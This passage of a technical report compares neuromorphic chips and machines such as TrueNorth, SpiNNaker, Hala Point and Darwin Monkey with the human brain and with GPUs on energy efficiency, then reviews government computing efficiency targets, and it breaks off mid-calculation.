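The single-chip goal comes from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), which scheduled hardware of that size for 2012 and working chips for 2013. It also scheduled the design, but not the construction, of a 100-million-neuron system for 2013. HRL had announced in 2008 that later phases would reach 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, according to Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008).

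IBM announced the end goal in August 2011, including the figures of one kilowatt for power and two litres for volume. DARPA's own summary of the program gives neither figure and describes the goal only as low-power computers "that scale to biological levels".

The sources also disagree about how many synapses the brain has. HRL put the number at 1,000 trillion in its announcement, while Scientific American put it at 100 trillion. IBM's machine would therefore have had a tenth as many synapses as a brain by HRL's figure, or the same number by Scientific American's. Its 10 billion neurons would have been about an eighth of the human total.

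Under the schedule for the program's early phases, IBM planned to spend the first nine months, from November 2008, on tiny electronic devices that could change the strength of a connection as a synapse does. Later phases moved on to small circuits, then a complete chip and then systems of several chips. Modha (2008), in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*, declined to give a date for the end goal and wrote that it was "inevitable, but is unpredictable". SyNAPSE therefore set a target but made no forecast that could be checked against a later year.

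Even if the machine had met its one-kilowatt target, it would have used 50 times the brain's 20 watts, making it a fiftieth as efficient as a brain with the same number of synapses and the same activity.

### How TrueNorth saves energy

Moving data between memory and processor wastes much of an ordinary computer's energy, as Mead had argued. TrueNorth avoids most of this movement by dividing the chip into 4,096 small cores, each with its own memory beside its computing circuits.

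A core has 256 input lines and 256 neurons. The lines and neurons form a grid with 65,536 crossing points, and one bit of memory at each point records whether that line connects to that neuron. These crossing points are the chip's synapses. (Across all the cores they add up to 268 million, which IBM calls 256 million because it counts in units of 2^20.)

When a pulse arrives on an input line, the core reads that line's row of the grid and adds a small stored number to the running total of every neuron the line connects to. A neuron whose total passes a threshold sends out its own pulse, and a network on the chip carries that pulse to an input line on the same core or another one. Lines that receive no pulse cause no additions, so the chip does little arithmetic when pulses are rare.

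Most chips also have a clock, a signal that switches up to billions of times a second to keep the circuits in step. Distributing this signal uses energy even in parts of the chip that have nothing to compute. TrueNorth has no such clock, and its circuits start working when data reaches them. A much slower signal, sent a thousand times a second, marks the time steps in which its neurons update.

These savings required a lot of silicon. TrueNorth has 5.4 billion transistors, more than any earlier IBM chip, and most of them are inactive at any moment. Gill Pratt, the DARPA program manager, argued in DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) that transistors had become cheap enough for designers to leave most of them inactive, as the brain does with neurons.

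IBM built TrueNorth without the new kind of synaptic device that DARPA had originally wanted and that the program's early phase had developed. The chip instead stores its connections in ordinary digital memory, which takes up much more room. DARPA had specified 10 billion synapses per square centimetre, but TrueNorth, at 4.3 square centimetres, has about 60 million per square centimetre, roughly 170 times fewer.

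TrueNorth also left out learning. "Plastic" in the program's name means that connections change with experience, but the chip's connections stay fixed while it runs. Engineers train a network on another computer and copy the result onto the chip. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, listed learning on the chip as future work. HRL's team built a chip that learned as it ran and flew it on a small drone in 2014, but that chip had only 576 neurons.

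### What IBM measured in 2014

IBM reported that TrueNorth performed 46 billion synaptic operations per joule when simulating networks whose connections loop back on themselves, so each operation used about 22 picojoules. At 70 milliwatts, the chip performed about 3.2 billion operations per second, or about 13 per synapse.

That is 75 to 750 times the brain's 29 to 290 femtojoules per synaptic event, the range that follows from Olin-Ammentorp's assumptions.

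TrueNorth performed only a few times as many operations per joule as ordinary hardware. NVIDIA's K40, a leading graphics chip of the time, was rated at 4.3 trillion 32-bit FLOP per second on 235 watts, or 1.8×10^10 FLOP per joule. A multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOP, so TrueNorth's synaptic operations per joule were about five times the K40's multiply-accumulates per joule. A synaptic operation is also simpler than a multiply-accumulate, since it involves no multiplication.

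TrueNorth's larger advantage was that it could do a task with fewer operations. In IBM's main demonstration, the chip detected people, cyclists and vehicles in street video of 400 by 240 pixels at 30 frames a second. It used 63 milliwatts, or about 2 millijoules per frame.

IBM researchers reported that TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose processor simulating the same network, according to Scientific American. DARPA reported that the chip used about 100 times less energy than the best conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests.

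The 176,000-fold figure is a poor guide to TrueNorth's practical benefit because it compares the chip with an ordinary processor simulating its neurons one pulse at a time. That is a very inefficient way to recognise objects such as cyclists, and an engineer with an ordinary processor would choose a program that suited it. DARPA's hundredfold saving is closer to what a user would have gained, although it depends on which tests and rival systems DARPA chose.

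Even the figure of 46 billion synaptic operations per joule depends on the workload. IBM later reported up to 400 billion for networks in which neurons fire often and have many active connections. The ninefold difference suggests that much of the chip's 70 milliwatts keeps it running whether or not pulses arrive. A network whose neurons fire as rarely as the brain's, less than once a second on average, would use somewhat less power but do many fewer operations per joule.

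Some AI researchers doubted that the chip could do useful work. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, objected in 2014 that nobody had shown networks of pulsing neurons to be nearly as accurate as the best ordinary neural networks. IBM's team partly answered this objection in 2016, when it adapted the training methods of ordinary image-recognition networks to TrueNorth. The chip came close to the best accuracy of the time on several standard tests, while processing more than 6,000 small images per joule.

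### Scaling TrueNorth up to the end goal

TrueNorth chips can connect directly to their neighbours, so the simplest way to judge the chip against the end goal is to multiply it. For 10 billion neurons, a builder would need 10,000 chips:

10,000 × 0.07 watts = 700 watts,

which is below the one-kilowatt limit. For 100 trillion synapses, the builder would need about 390,000:

390,000 × 0.07 watts = 27,000 watts,

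or 27 times the limit.

The answers differ because TrueNorth has only 256 synapses for each neuron, while the end goal called for 10,000. Modha's view in 2008 favours counting synapses, since he wrote that the computation, memory, power and space needed to represent a brain all seem to grow with the number of synapses, and that the brain is better described as a "synaptic network" than a neural one. The chip met DARPA's goal for neurons, as he announced in 2014, but it had about a fortieth of the synapses DARPA planned for a chip of that size.

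Both sums count only the chips, but a large machine also needs circuit boards, power supplies, cooling and links between chips. In 2014 Modha set out a plan for a rack of 4,096 chips that would use about 4 kilowatts, or 1 watt per chip, 14 times what the chip itself used.

| What the machine must match | Chips | Power, chips only | Power at 1 watt per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion neurons | 10,000 | 0.7 kilowatts | 10 kilowatts |
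| 100 trillion synapses | about 390,000 | 27 kilowatts | about 390 kilowatts |

With this allowance, even the easier version misses the power goal by a factor of ten. Engineers usually plan a first rack cautiously, so a better design might have reduced the overhead. But the links between chips would probably have become a bigger problem as the machine grew, because a larger share of the pulses would have had to travel over them, and sending a pulse between chips takes much more energy than sending it across one.

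TrueNorth could not have met the two-litre volume goal by either count. Silicon chips are usually about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, so 10,000 bare TrueNorth chips stacked without gaps would fill about 3 litres, and 390,000 would fill more than 120. Meeting the goal would have required the much denser synapses that DARPA originally specified.

### The simulation with 100 trillion synapses

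In 2012, two years before it announced TrueNorth, IBM simulated a network with 100 trillion synapses in software. It used a program called Compass, which Preissl, Wong and colleagues describe in *Compass* as a simulator for the TrueNorth design. They used it with a map of the long-distance pathways in a macaque monkey's brain. Compass also let IBM's engineers write applications and check the chip's logic before they had a chip.

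For the largest run, IBM used all 96 racks of Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. Modha estimated that a computer able to run it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large power stations. That figure is Sequoia's power draw, roughly 8 megawatts, multiplied by 1,500.

The run met only the synapse count in the end goal, and missed the power goal by a factor of 12 million. It was also not a detailed model of a human brain. Each simulated core had the same 256-by-256 grid as a TrueNorth core, so the network needed at least 390 billion neurons to reach 100 trillion synapses. That is more than four times the number of neurons in a human brain.

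The 12 gigawatts is 600 million times the brain's power, within DARPA's range of a million to a billion. But the figure measures how inefficiently a general-purpose supercomputer simulates this kind of network, not how much power a computer would need to do what a brain does.

### After SyNAPSE

DARPA had spent about $53 million on IBM's part of the program by August 2014, according to Scientific American. SyNAPSE is now complete, according to a notice on the copy of its program page at Granted AI, a directory of research funding. IBM continued to build larger systems from the same chip. In 2014 it had a 16-chip board with 16 million neurons, and Modha (2019) described a 64-chip system as the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built. That system had 64 million neurons but only about 16 billion synapses, one six-thousandth of the end goal. Other groups later built much larger neuromorphic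 machines.

IBM announced its next major design, NorthPole, in 2023. Modha (2025), in *EE Times Interview by Sunny Bains*, presents it as part of the same line of work as SyNAPSE and TrueNorth. NorthPole no longer uses pulses; it runs ordinary neural networks with 8-, 4- or 2-bit arithmetic and has a conventional clock. It still places memory beside computation, as TrueNorth did. It has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory on the chip, and it doesn't fetch connection strengths from outside while it runs.

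IBM reported that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's V100 on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The V100 is a fair comparison for the design because both chips use similar transistors, but it was six years old at the time of the report. In 2025 IBM described a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that could perform 1.15×10^17 4-bit operations per second on 30 kilowatts. That is 3.8×10^12 operations per joule for the whole system at peak, about 80 times TrueNorth's figure for a typical network. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server reaches about 5×10^12 at the same precision, with newer transistors.

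NorthPole is not much better than TrueNorth at holding a very large network. Its memory can hold at most about 450 million 4-bit connection strengths, less than twice TrueNorth's number of synapses, so storing 100 trillion of them would take more than 220,000 chips.

AI chips also have too little memory for SyNAPSE's end goal, although they are fast enough for it. If each of the 100 trillion synapses handled 13 operations a second, as in IBM's test of TrueNorth, the machine would need to perform 1.3×10^15 synaptic operations a second. One B200, rated at exactly one kilowatt, could do the equivalent multiply-accumulates at 4-bit precision using less than a third of its rated capacity. But its 180 gigabytes of memory would hold only 0.4% of the connection strengths. Storing all of them would take about 280 B200s, rated at 280 kilowatts in total.

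## Brain-scale neuromorphic machines and roadmaps after 2013

A year before IBM announced TrueNorth, two engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published a plan for reaching the brain's efficiency with analog circuits, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (Hasler and Marr, 2013). They argued that digital chips had hit a "power efficiency wall" and that the brain was 100 million to a billion times as efficient as a chip at that limit. They thought analog circuits could close the gap once transistors shrank to 10 nanometres. Digital chips have since become much more efficient than the supposed limit, while leading analog chips are still about a million times less efficient than the paper's estimate for the brain.

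Several groups also built large neuromorphic machines in these years. One of the largest, Darwin Monkey at Zhejiang University in China, has more than 2 billion electronic neurons and draws about 2 kilowatts. Enough copies to match the brain's neuron count would draw about 86 kilowatts, and enough to provide 10^14 synapses would draw about 2 megawatts.

### The digital wall and the analog route

Hasler and Marr measured efficiency in multiply-accumulates per joule, each multiply-accumulate counting as two FLOP. They plotted the efficiency of digital processors over time, adjusting every figure to 32-bit arithmetic. Efficiency fell behind its old trend when the smallest features on a chip reached 90 to 65 nanometres, and levelled off at about 10^10 multiply-accumulates per joule, or 100 picojoules per operation. They suggested that this happened because very small transistors differ too much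 from one another, so designers have to make them larger, which takes more energy.

The wall is higher for shorter numbers because the energy needed to multiply them is roughly proportional to the square of their length. At 8 bits, it is about 16 times higher.

They assumed that the brain has 10^12 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and that a neuron's dendrites, the branches that collect its inputs, do as much computation as a speech-recognition program that listens for particular words. This gave 10^20 multiply-accumulates per second, or 5×10^18 per joule at 20 watts.

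| System, by the 2013 estimates | Multiply-accumulates per joule |
|---|---|
| Digital wall, 32-bit | 10^10 |
| Digital wall, 8-bit | 1.7×10^11 |
| Ordinary analog multiplication | 10^13 |
| Analog dendrite circuit at 2.5 volts | 4.5×10^15 |
| Analog dendrite circuit at 0.18 volts | 4.5×10^16 |
| Brain | 5×10^18 |

The estimate for the brain is very high. By their own formula, a neuron with 1,000 synapses needs about 11 million multiply-accumulates a second, so 10^12 neurons would need about 10^19, a tenth of the number they used. The formula also assumes that a computer recalculates the state of every dendrite thousands of times a second, whether or not a pulse has arrived. At their average firing rate of one pulse every two seconds, counting one multiply-accumulate per arriving pulse gives 2.5×10^13 per joule, 2,500 times the 32-bit wall instead of 500 million times.

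Their analog approach started with the transistors used in flash memory. Each has a floating gate, an insulated piece of conductor that holds charge for years. The charge controls how much current the transistor passes, so one transistor can both store a connection strength and multiply by it. Circuits that imitate dendrites would be up to 450 times as efficient as ordinary analog multiplication, and running them at the brain's low voltages would improve efficiency another tenfold. That left a gap of about a factor of 100, which they hoped to close by making the circuits smaller.

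These figures leave out the energy needed to send pulses between neurons. Hasler and Marr estimated that sending one bit to a neighbouring chip takes 31 picojoules and sending a pulse across a circuit board takes 2 nanojoules. Sending a trillion one-bit pulses a second between neighbouring chips would use about 30 watts, more than a whole brain uses. One watt would be enough to send only 0.05% of those pulses across a board. Nearly all connections would therefore have to stay within a chip.

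They estimated that a machine with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses would need 300,000 analog chips, costing about $20 million. They gave no year, so the 10-nanometre claim is a forecast of what would be possible at that stage of chip technology.

### What happened to the wall and the analog route

The wall accurately described digital chips in 2013. NVIDIA's K40, launched that year, could do about 9×10^9 32-bit multiply-accumulates per joule. Later hardware has exceeded the wall. The supercomputer KAIROS achieves about 3.7×10^10 multiply-accumulates per joule at 64 bits, nearly four times the 32-bit wall. At 8 bits, NVIDIA's rating for the B200 is 13 times the 8-bit wall.

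Hasler and Marr allowed that a new design might break through, such as a chip without a clock, whose speed depends on the average delay in its circuits rather than the longest. Conventional clocked chips broke through instead, helped by better transistors and by instructions that do many calculations at once.

Chip makers began selling 10-nanometre processors around 2017, but the analog circuits did not shrink to that size. The paper rated the risk that manufacturers would never make a 10-nanometre floating-gate device as "very low". Flash-memory makers instead stopped shrinking their flat cells at about 15 nanometres and began stacking larger ones in layers.

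IBM's analog chip HERMES uses a different kind of memory, in a 14-nanometre process. At best, it performs about 4.9×10^12 multiply-accumulates per joule, half of what the roadmap gave for ordinary analog multiplication in 2013. Its more precise mode has a quarter of its best efficiency. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* attributes the slow progress of such chips partly to variation between memory devices and the need to design hardware and algorithms together.

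The roadmap also described a $2 analog chip for phones that would do 10^13 multiply-accumulates a second on one milliwatt. At the B200's 4-bit efficiency, that much arithmetic takes about 2 watts, so digital chips have not reached the efficiency the roadmap described.

### Neurogrid and "A Neuromorph's Prospectus"

Kwabena Boahen, who had worked in Mead's laboratory, led the Stanford group that described Neurogrid in 2014. Neurogrid is a board of 16 chips that simulates a million neurons in real time. Analog circuits calculate what each neuron does, and digital pulses carry the results between neurons. The group measured the board's power use at about 3 watts, or 3 microwatts per neuron, which is about 13,000 times the brain's average.

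Neurogrid has about 6 billion connections but no separate circuit for each one. Stanford University's *Stanford scientists create circuit board modeled on the human brain* explains that the designers saved power by letting some synapses share circuits. Neurogrid therefore can't store billions of independently adjustable connection strengths, as a brain presumably can.

Boahen told Stanford that "the brain is hard to match", and wrote that a personal computer simulating a mouse's cortex uses 40,000 times as much power as the cortex itself.

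His 2017 paper "A Neuromorph's Prospectus" argued for this mixture of analog computation and digital communication. He had earlier told Scientific American that he wanted "something that will compute even when the components are too small to be reliable". An analog circuit that adds up many small currents loses only a little accuracy if one transistor fails.

The case for switching soon depended on ordinary chips no longer improving. Stanford News' *As Moore's law nears its physical limits* (2017), an article on the paper, declared that Moore's law had "reached its end". That was premature, since NVIDIA's V100 had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and its H100 fit 80 billion into the same area in 2022.

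Boahen's group did build a more efficient chip, Braindrop. The 2018 prototype had 4,096 neurons and used 0.38 picojoules for the equivalent of one synaptic operation, about a sixtieth of TrueNorth's figure. Ordinary digital chips have almost caught up with Braindrop, since the B200 uses 0.44 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate at its rated speed.

Boahen has since turned to stacking circuits in layers to shorten the distance signals travel. In Stanford Engineering's *Kwabena Boahen*, he compares today's flat chips to Los Angeles and stacked ones to Manhattan. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, the energy used to move data grows roughly with the cube of a conventional system's size. Placing memory beside the computing circuits reduces this to the square, and stacking could reduce it to the power of 1.5. A system ten times larger would then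 need about 32 times as much energy to move data, instead of 1,000 times. This works only if few pulses travel at once, because a stack is hard to cool.

### The Human Brain Project's two machines

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, supported two neuromorphic machines. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, has a million small processor cores that simulate neurons in software. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits.

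SpiNNaker's designers aimed to simulate a billion neurons in real time, about 1% of the number in the human brain. The University of Manchester switched on the full million-core machine in 2018, and it needs a power supply of up to 100 kilowatts. Its cores sleep until a pulse arrives, which Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes calls event-driven processing in an interview for *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026).

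Hasler and Marr expected SpiNNaker to approach the efficiency of the digital wall but not exceed it, because it runs ordinary instructions. A later test supports their scepticism. In 2020 Rhodes and colleagues used SpiNNaker to simulate a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The simulation ran in real time, which had not been achieved with this model on graphics chips. But each synaptic event used about 0.6 microjoules, which is similar to the figure for graphics chips and millions of times what the brain uses.

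*Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) reports running the same model on a commercially available reprogrammable chip, 1.2 times faster than real time. It reports an energy use of 25 nanojoules per event, about a twenty-fourth of SpiNNaker's.

SpiNNaker's successor, SpiNNaker2, is now a commercial product. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that the German company Sparxity, formerly SpiNNcloud, has installed JUBIS, a machine with 656,640 SpiNNaker2 cores, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. Each chip has 152 cores, so JUBIS contains 4,320 chips. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* lists a power draw of 0.72 watts per chip. At that rate, the chips would draw about 3 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the machine. Sparxity is now expanding into running AI models.

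BrainScaleS opened to outside users in 2016 with 20 silicon wafers, each holding about 200,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Its designers allowed up to 2 kilowatts of power per wafer. The analog circuits run about 10,000 times faster than real neurons, so researchers can simulate a day of brain activity in about 9 seconds.

The later BrainScaleS-2 chip was inefficient at ordinary arithmetic despite its analog circuits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts it at 9.3×10^9 operations per joule, about 700 times lower than the digital SpiNNaker2. The Heidelberg group built it for research on learning and used an older manufacturing process, so this figure is weak evidence of how efficient an analog chip could be.

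### Hala Point, DeepSouth and Darwin Monkey

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a microwave-sized machine built from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Before it arrived, the Sandia researcher James Bradley Aimone said in Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* that there was "a lot of reason to expect" more biological-like capabilities at that scale. Hala Point is a research machine, and Intel does not plan to sell it, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia pushes the neuromorphic AI envelope with Hala Point supercomputer* (2024).

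Intel also reported that Hala Point could perform 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on a conventional neural network, more than three times the B200's rating without sparsity. But Intel's engineers fed the network random noise, so it did no useful task. They had also removed nine-tenths of its connections, and only a tenth of its neurons were active at a time. Intel seems to have counted the skipped operations as if the chips had done them. If so, the chips did only about one in a hundred of the operations counted. Skipping work is a legitimate way to save energy, but it helps users only if the network still gives good answers with so much removed.

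In December 2023, Western Sydney University announced a larger machine, DeepSouth, which would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations a second and start work by April 2024. The university's announcement, *ICNS to build brain-scale supercomputer*, says this rate would rival the human brain's, which it puts at 10^18 mathematical operations a second. The two numbers agree only if each synaptic operation counts as about 4,400 mathematical operations, far more than the 1 to 100 FLOP that Carlsmith allowed.

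The university didn't say how many neurons DeepSouth would have or how much power it would need, only that it would need less power than other supercomputers. It planned to use reprogrammable chips of the same general kind as the one in the cortex simulation. At 25 nanojoules per event, 228 trillion events a second would take 5.7 megawatts. DeepSouth would have to be far more efficient than that to be practical for a university. There seems to be no public measurement from a finished machine, so the forecast remains unconfirmed.

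Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey in August 2025. EHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) reports the laboratory's own figures of 960 chips, more than 2 billion neurons, more than 100 billion synapses, and a power draw of about 2,000 watts under typical conditions.

*突破性进展!国际首台,研制成功* (江, 2025) reports that the team has used the machine to simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques, and to run a version of the DeepSeek language model. It describes the machine's neuron count as close to a macaque's. A macaque has about 6 billion neurons, of which fewer than 2 billion are in the cortex, so the comparison holds only for the cortex. Darwin Monkey also has only about 50 synapses per neuron, which gives it far fewer connections than even the cortex.

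### The machines scaled to a human brain

The table multiplies each machine's power by the number of copies needed to reach 86 billion neurons, and separately by the number needed to reach 10^14 synapses. A human brain has that many of both and uses about 20 watts.

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Basis for power | At 86 billion neurons | At 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
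| Neurogrid (2014) | 1 million | about 6 billion, shared | 3 W | Measured | 260 kW | 50 kW |
| BrainScaleS (2016) | 4 million | 1 billion | 40 kW | Design maximum | 860 MW | 4,000 MW |
| SpiNNaker (2018) | 1 billion (design) | 1 trillion (design) | 100 kW | Maximum supply | 8.6 MW | 10 MW |
| Hala Point (2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2.6 kW | Announced maximum | 190 kW | 2 MW |
| DeepSouth (planned for 2024) | not announced | not announced | not announced | None | unknown | unknown |
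| Darwin Monkey (2025) | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | 2 kW | Announced, typical use | 86 kW | 2 MW |

Darwin Monkey comes closest to the brain's efficiency when the machines are scaled up to the brain's number of neurons, but it would still use about 4,300 times the brain's power. Neurogrid comes closest when they are scaled to 10^14 synapses, but only because its synapses share circuits. Hala Point and Darwin Monkey would need about 100,000 times the brain's power to reach that many synapses. The synapse column is the better guide for these two because each of their neurons has only 50 to 110 synapses, compared with more than 1,000 in the brain.

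Some of the results are lower when adjusted for speed. BrainScaleS simulates 10,000 seconds of brain activity in one second. Dividing its results by that factor gives an energy use per simulated second equivalent to about 86 kilowatts by neuron count and 400 kilowatts by synapse count. Intel reports that Hala Point can run its full set of neurons 20 times faster than a brain, which would reduce its entries to about 10 and 100 kilowatts if it uses no more power at that speed. But a machine that has to react to the world in real time can't use the extra speed, and slowing it down may not reduce its power use proportionally.

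Multiplying also assumes that thousands of copies would work together without extra communication, which is as unrealistic here as it was for TrueNorth. Communication takes a lot of power in the brain too. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that grey matter uses about 1.67 watts for communication and only 0.05 watts for computation. The scaled power figures are therefore probably too low for any machine that needs long-distance connections.

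The machines' neurons are also much simpler than real ones, and most of the numbers give a machine's capacity, not the size of a network that did something useful. Even a 20-watt machine with as many neurons and synapses as a brain might not do what a brain does.

### Why mainstream AI still runs on graphics chips

A synaptic operation uses about a fifth as much energy as a multiply-accumulate, so a network that needs more than five pulses to replace one multiply-accumulate uses more energy on arithmetic. Many pulse-based networks represent a number by how often a neuron fires, which can take up to 15 pulses for a 4-bit number.

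Hasler and Marr warned in 2013 that a network which encodes numbers as firing rates performs the same computation as an ordinary neural network, so the pulses don't make it more efficient. Sending the extra pulses also uses energy. Hasler and Marr estimated that a cortex signalling with rates of 3 to 300 pulses a second would use about 100 times as much power as the real one.

Memory is another obstacle, because the memory beside the computing circuits on neuromorphic chips takes up a lot of silicon. A language model with a trillion 8-bit connection strengths would fill about eight Hala Points, which together contain more than 9,000 chips and draw up to 21 kilowatts. Six B200s could hold the model on 6 kilowatts, because they store most of their data in denser memory chips next to the processor.

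AI companies also process many users' requests in batches, which spreads the energy used to fetch data from those memory chips across the requests. Batching removes much of the waste that neuromorphic designs were meant to avoid.

Graphics chips also have a software advantage, because pulse-based networks are hard to train and developers have far better tools for ordinary ones. Most neuromorphic chips, like TrueNorth, rely on other hardware for training, usually graphics chips. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, data centres are therefore unlikely to soon install racks of neuromorphic chips beside NVIDIA's.

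Neuromorphic researchers reply that batches are useless for many tasks. A robot has one camera and must react to each image immediately, so it can't wait to collect 100. Much of what the camera sees doesn't change between images, and an event-driven chip can skip those parts. Intel says Loihi systems have run some AI and optimisation tasks using a hundredth of the energy that conventional processors need, and up to 50 times faster.

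Researchers at Delft University of Technology flew a drone using a Loihi chip, which ran a network that processed the camera's signals and steered the drone. The hardware drew 0.94 watts even when the network was idle, and running the network added only 7 to 12 milliwatts, about a hundredth as much. The energy per synaptic operation therefore hardly affected the total power, and reducing the idle power would do more to lengthen the flight.

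The researchers' argument is convincing for sensors, drones and other small devices that wait for something to happen. It is weaker for large language models, which do dense calculations for many users at once. Rhodes told Scallan that keeping memory close to computation limits which algorithms a machine can run, and that part of his group's work is to find algorithms that fit. Neuromorphic chips may eventually beat graphics chips on mainstream AI if researchers find large networks that work well with most of their neurons inactive.

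## Government and industry targets for efficient computing

Besides paying for neuromorphic machines, governments and chip companies have set efficiency targets for computing in general. These include DARPA's 2008 exascale study, a 2015 White House challenge, the chip industry's 2020 Decadal Plan and the US Energy Department's 2022 EES2 pledge. Only the White House challenge used the brain as its benchmark, and it gave no figure for the brain's efficiency.

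| Effort | Level to reach | Date | Brain as yardstick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale study | 10^18 FLOP per second on 20 megawatts | 2015 | No |
| White House challenge | The energy efficiency of the human brain | None | Yes |
| Decadal Plan | More than a millionfold gain | Research goal for the 2020s | No, but its backers cite the brain as evidence |
| EES2 | A thousandfold gain | 2040 or 2042 | No |

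Supercomputers reached the first of the four targets seven years late, and the other three are still open. A government paper that followed the White House challenge also included a forecast for 2025, which was off by a factor of about 34.

### The exascale study

DARPA asked a group of engineers led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame whether mainstream technology could make computers a thousand times more powerful by 2015. The fastest supercomputers were then approaching 10^15 FLOP per second, so that meant reaching 10^18, or one exaFLOPS. The group published its answer in 2008 as *ExaScale Computing Study*.

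It set a power limit of about 20 megawatts for the largest machines, which would cost about $17.5 million a year at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour. The limit implies an efficiency of 10^18 / (2×10^7) = 5×10^10 FLOP per joule, or 50 gigaFLOPS per watt, a figure calculated without reference to the brain.

The group doubted that anyone could meet the target on time. It could not find any combination of mature technologies that would reach the target speed within the power limit, and its most ambitious silicon design needed about 68 megawatts. It also expected the energy used to move data to be harder to reduce than the energy used for arithmetic.

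These doubts about the date were justified. In August 2015 the most efficient supercomputer, Japan's Shoubu, reached 7 gigaFLOPS per watt, so an exaFLOPS machine with the same efficiency would have drawn about 140 megawatts. In May 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass one exaFLOPS. It ran at 1.1 exaFLOPS on 21 megawatts, or 52 gigaFLOPS per watt. It met the efficiency target but slightly exceeded the power limit.

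Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, did about 0.44 gigaFLOPS per watt. Reaching 50 by 2015 would have required efficiency to double every year. It doubled about every two years instead, so the same gain took 14 years. Frontier gets most of its speed from AMD graphics chips made of ordinary silicon, so it didn't need a new kind of device.

### The White House challenge

In October 2015 the White House chose a "grand challenge" for computing from more than 100 suggestions. *A Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenge for Future Computing* called for a computer that could learn from data, solve unfamiliar problems and "operate with the energy efficiency of the human brain".

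The announcement gave no operation count for the brain and said only that it uses less power than an incandescent light bulb. It set no deadline, but warned that many of the necessary breakthroughs "may take a decade or more". It said many experts thought transistors would never match the brain, and asked researchers to look beyond conventional processors. It credited SyNAPSE, among other programs, with early progress.

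The National Nanotechnology Initiative's question-and-answer page, *A Nanotechnology-Inspired Grand Challenge for Future Computing*, says the challenge came with no prize and no new funding. It lists "a measurable end-point" and clear milestones among the features of a good grand challenge, but says nobody had yet worked out how to measure progress on this one. It adds that the government did not want a replica of the brain and did not insist on neuromorphic chips.

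Without a measure, nobody can say whether a computer has met the challenge. Language models on data-centre chips are already more energy-efficient than the brain at one task, according to Olin-Ammentorp's comparison of energy per word. But computers are still thousands of times too inefficient when judged by the power that Darwin Monkey would need to match the brain's neuron count.

### The agencies' plan of 2016

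The US Departments of Energy and Defense, the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Intelligence Community followed up with a plan in 2016. *A Federal Vision for Future Computing* divides the work into seven areas and sets 5-, 10- and 15-year goals for each. These are the goals for three of the areas.

| Area | By 2021 | By 2026 | By 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
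| Devices and wiring | Make and test promising new devices | Create design tools for large digital and analog circuits | Predict a device's structure and performance from the needs of the whole system |
| Brain-inspired approaches | Turn findings from biology into information that computer designers can use | Reverse-engineer brain-like architectures into systems that engineers can prototype | Create large-scale design and simulation tools that run at exascale speeds |
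| Applications (security) | Handle routine cyberattacks automatically on large computers | Handle sophisticated attacks on large computers, and routine ones on compact, efficient computers | Handle sophisticated attacks on compact, efficient computers |

None of the goals specifies a number of operations per joule. The 15-year goals are not due until 2031, and scoring them even then would require deciding what counts as an efficient computer or a good design tool. Some of the 10-year goals, which came due in 2026, are similarly vague. On a generous reading, IBM's TrueNorth met the 10-year goal for brain-inspired approaches two years before the agencies set it.

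The paper does give one number for efficiency, outside its list of dated goals. It describes a hope that new kinds of computers will cut energy use "by over six orders of magnitude", from megawatts to watts, as biology has done. The baseline is the best systems of 2016, which did about 7 gigaFLOPS per watt at 64 bits. A millionfold gain would take that to 7×10^15 FLOP per joule. This is above Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for conventional chips, even though their estimate is for simpler 4-bit arithmetic. KAIROS, the record holder in June 2026, is only about ten times as efficient as Shoubu was in 2015.

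The agencies argued that the physics of information allows such a large reduction. But according to the paper, switching at the time used only about five orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit. Even perfect switches would therefore fall short of that reduction by a factor of ten or more. Engineers would have to make up the difference by wasting less energy in wires, which the paper says waste more energy than the switches do, or by using fewer switches for each operation.

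### The forecast of 50 exaFLOPS by 2025

In its discussion of software, the paper predicts that on "the present trend" a 50-exaFLOPS computer drawing 20 megawatts could lead the TOP500 by 2025. This is a forecast, although a hedged one, and it implies an efficiency of

5×10^19 / (2×10^7) = 2.5×10^12 FLOP per joule,

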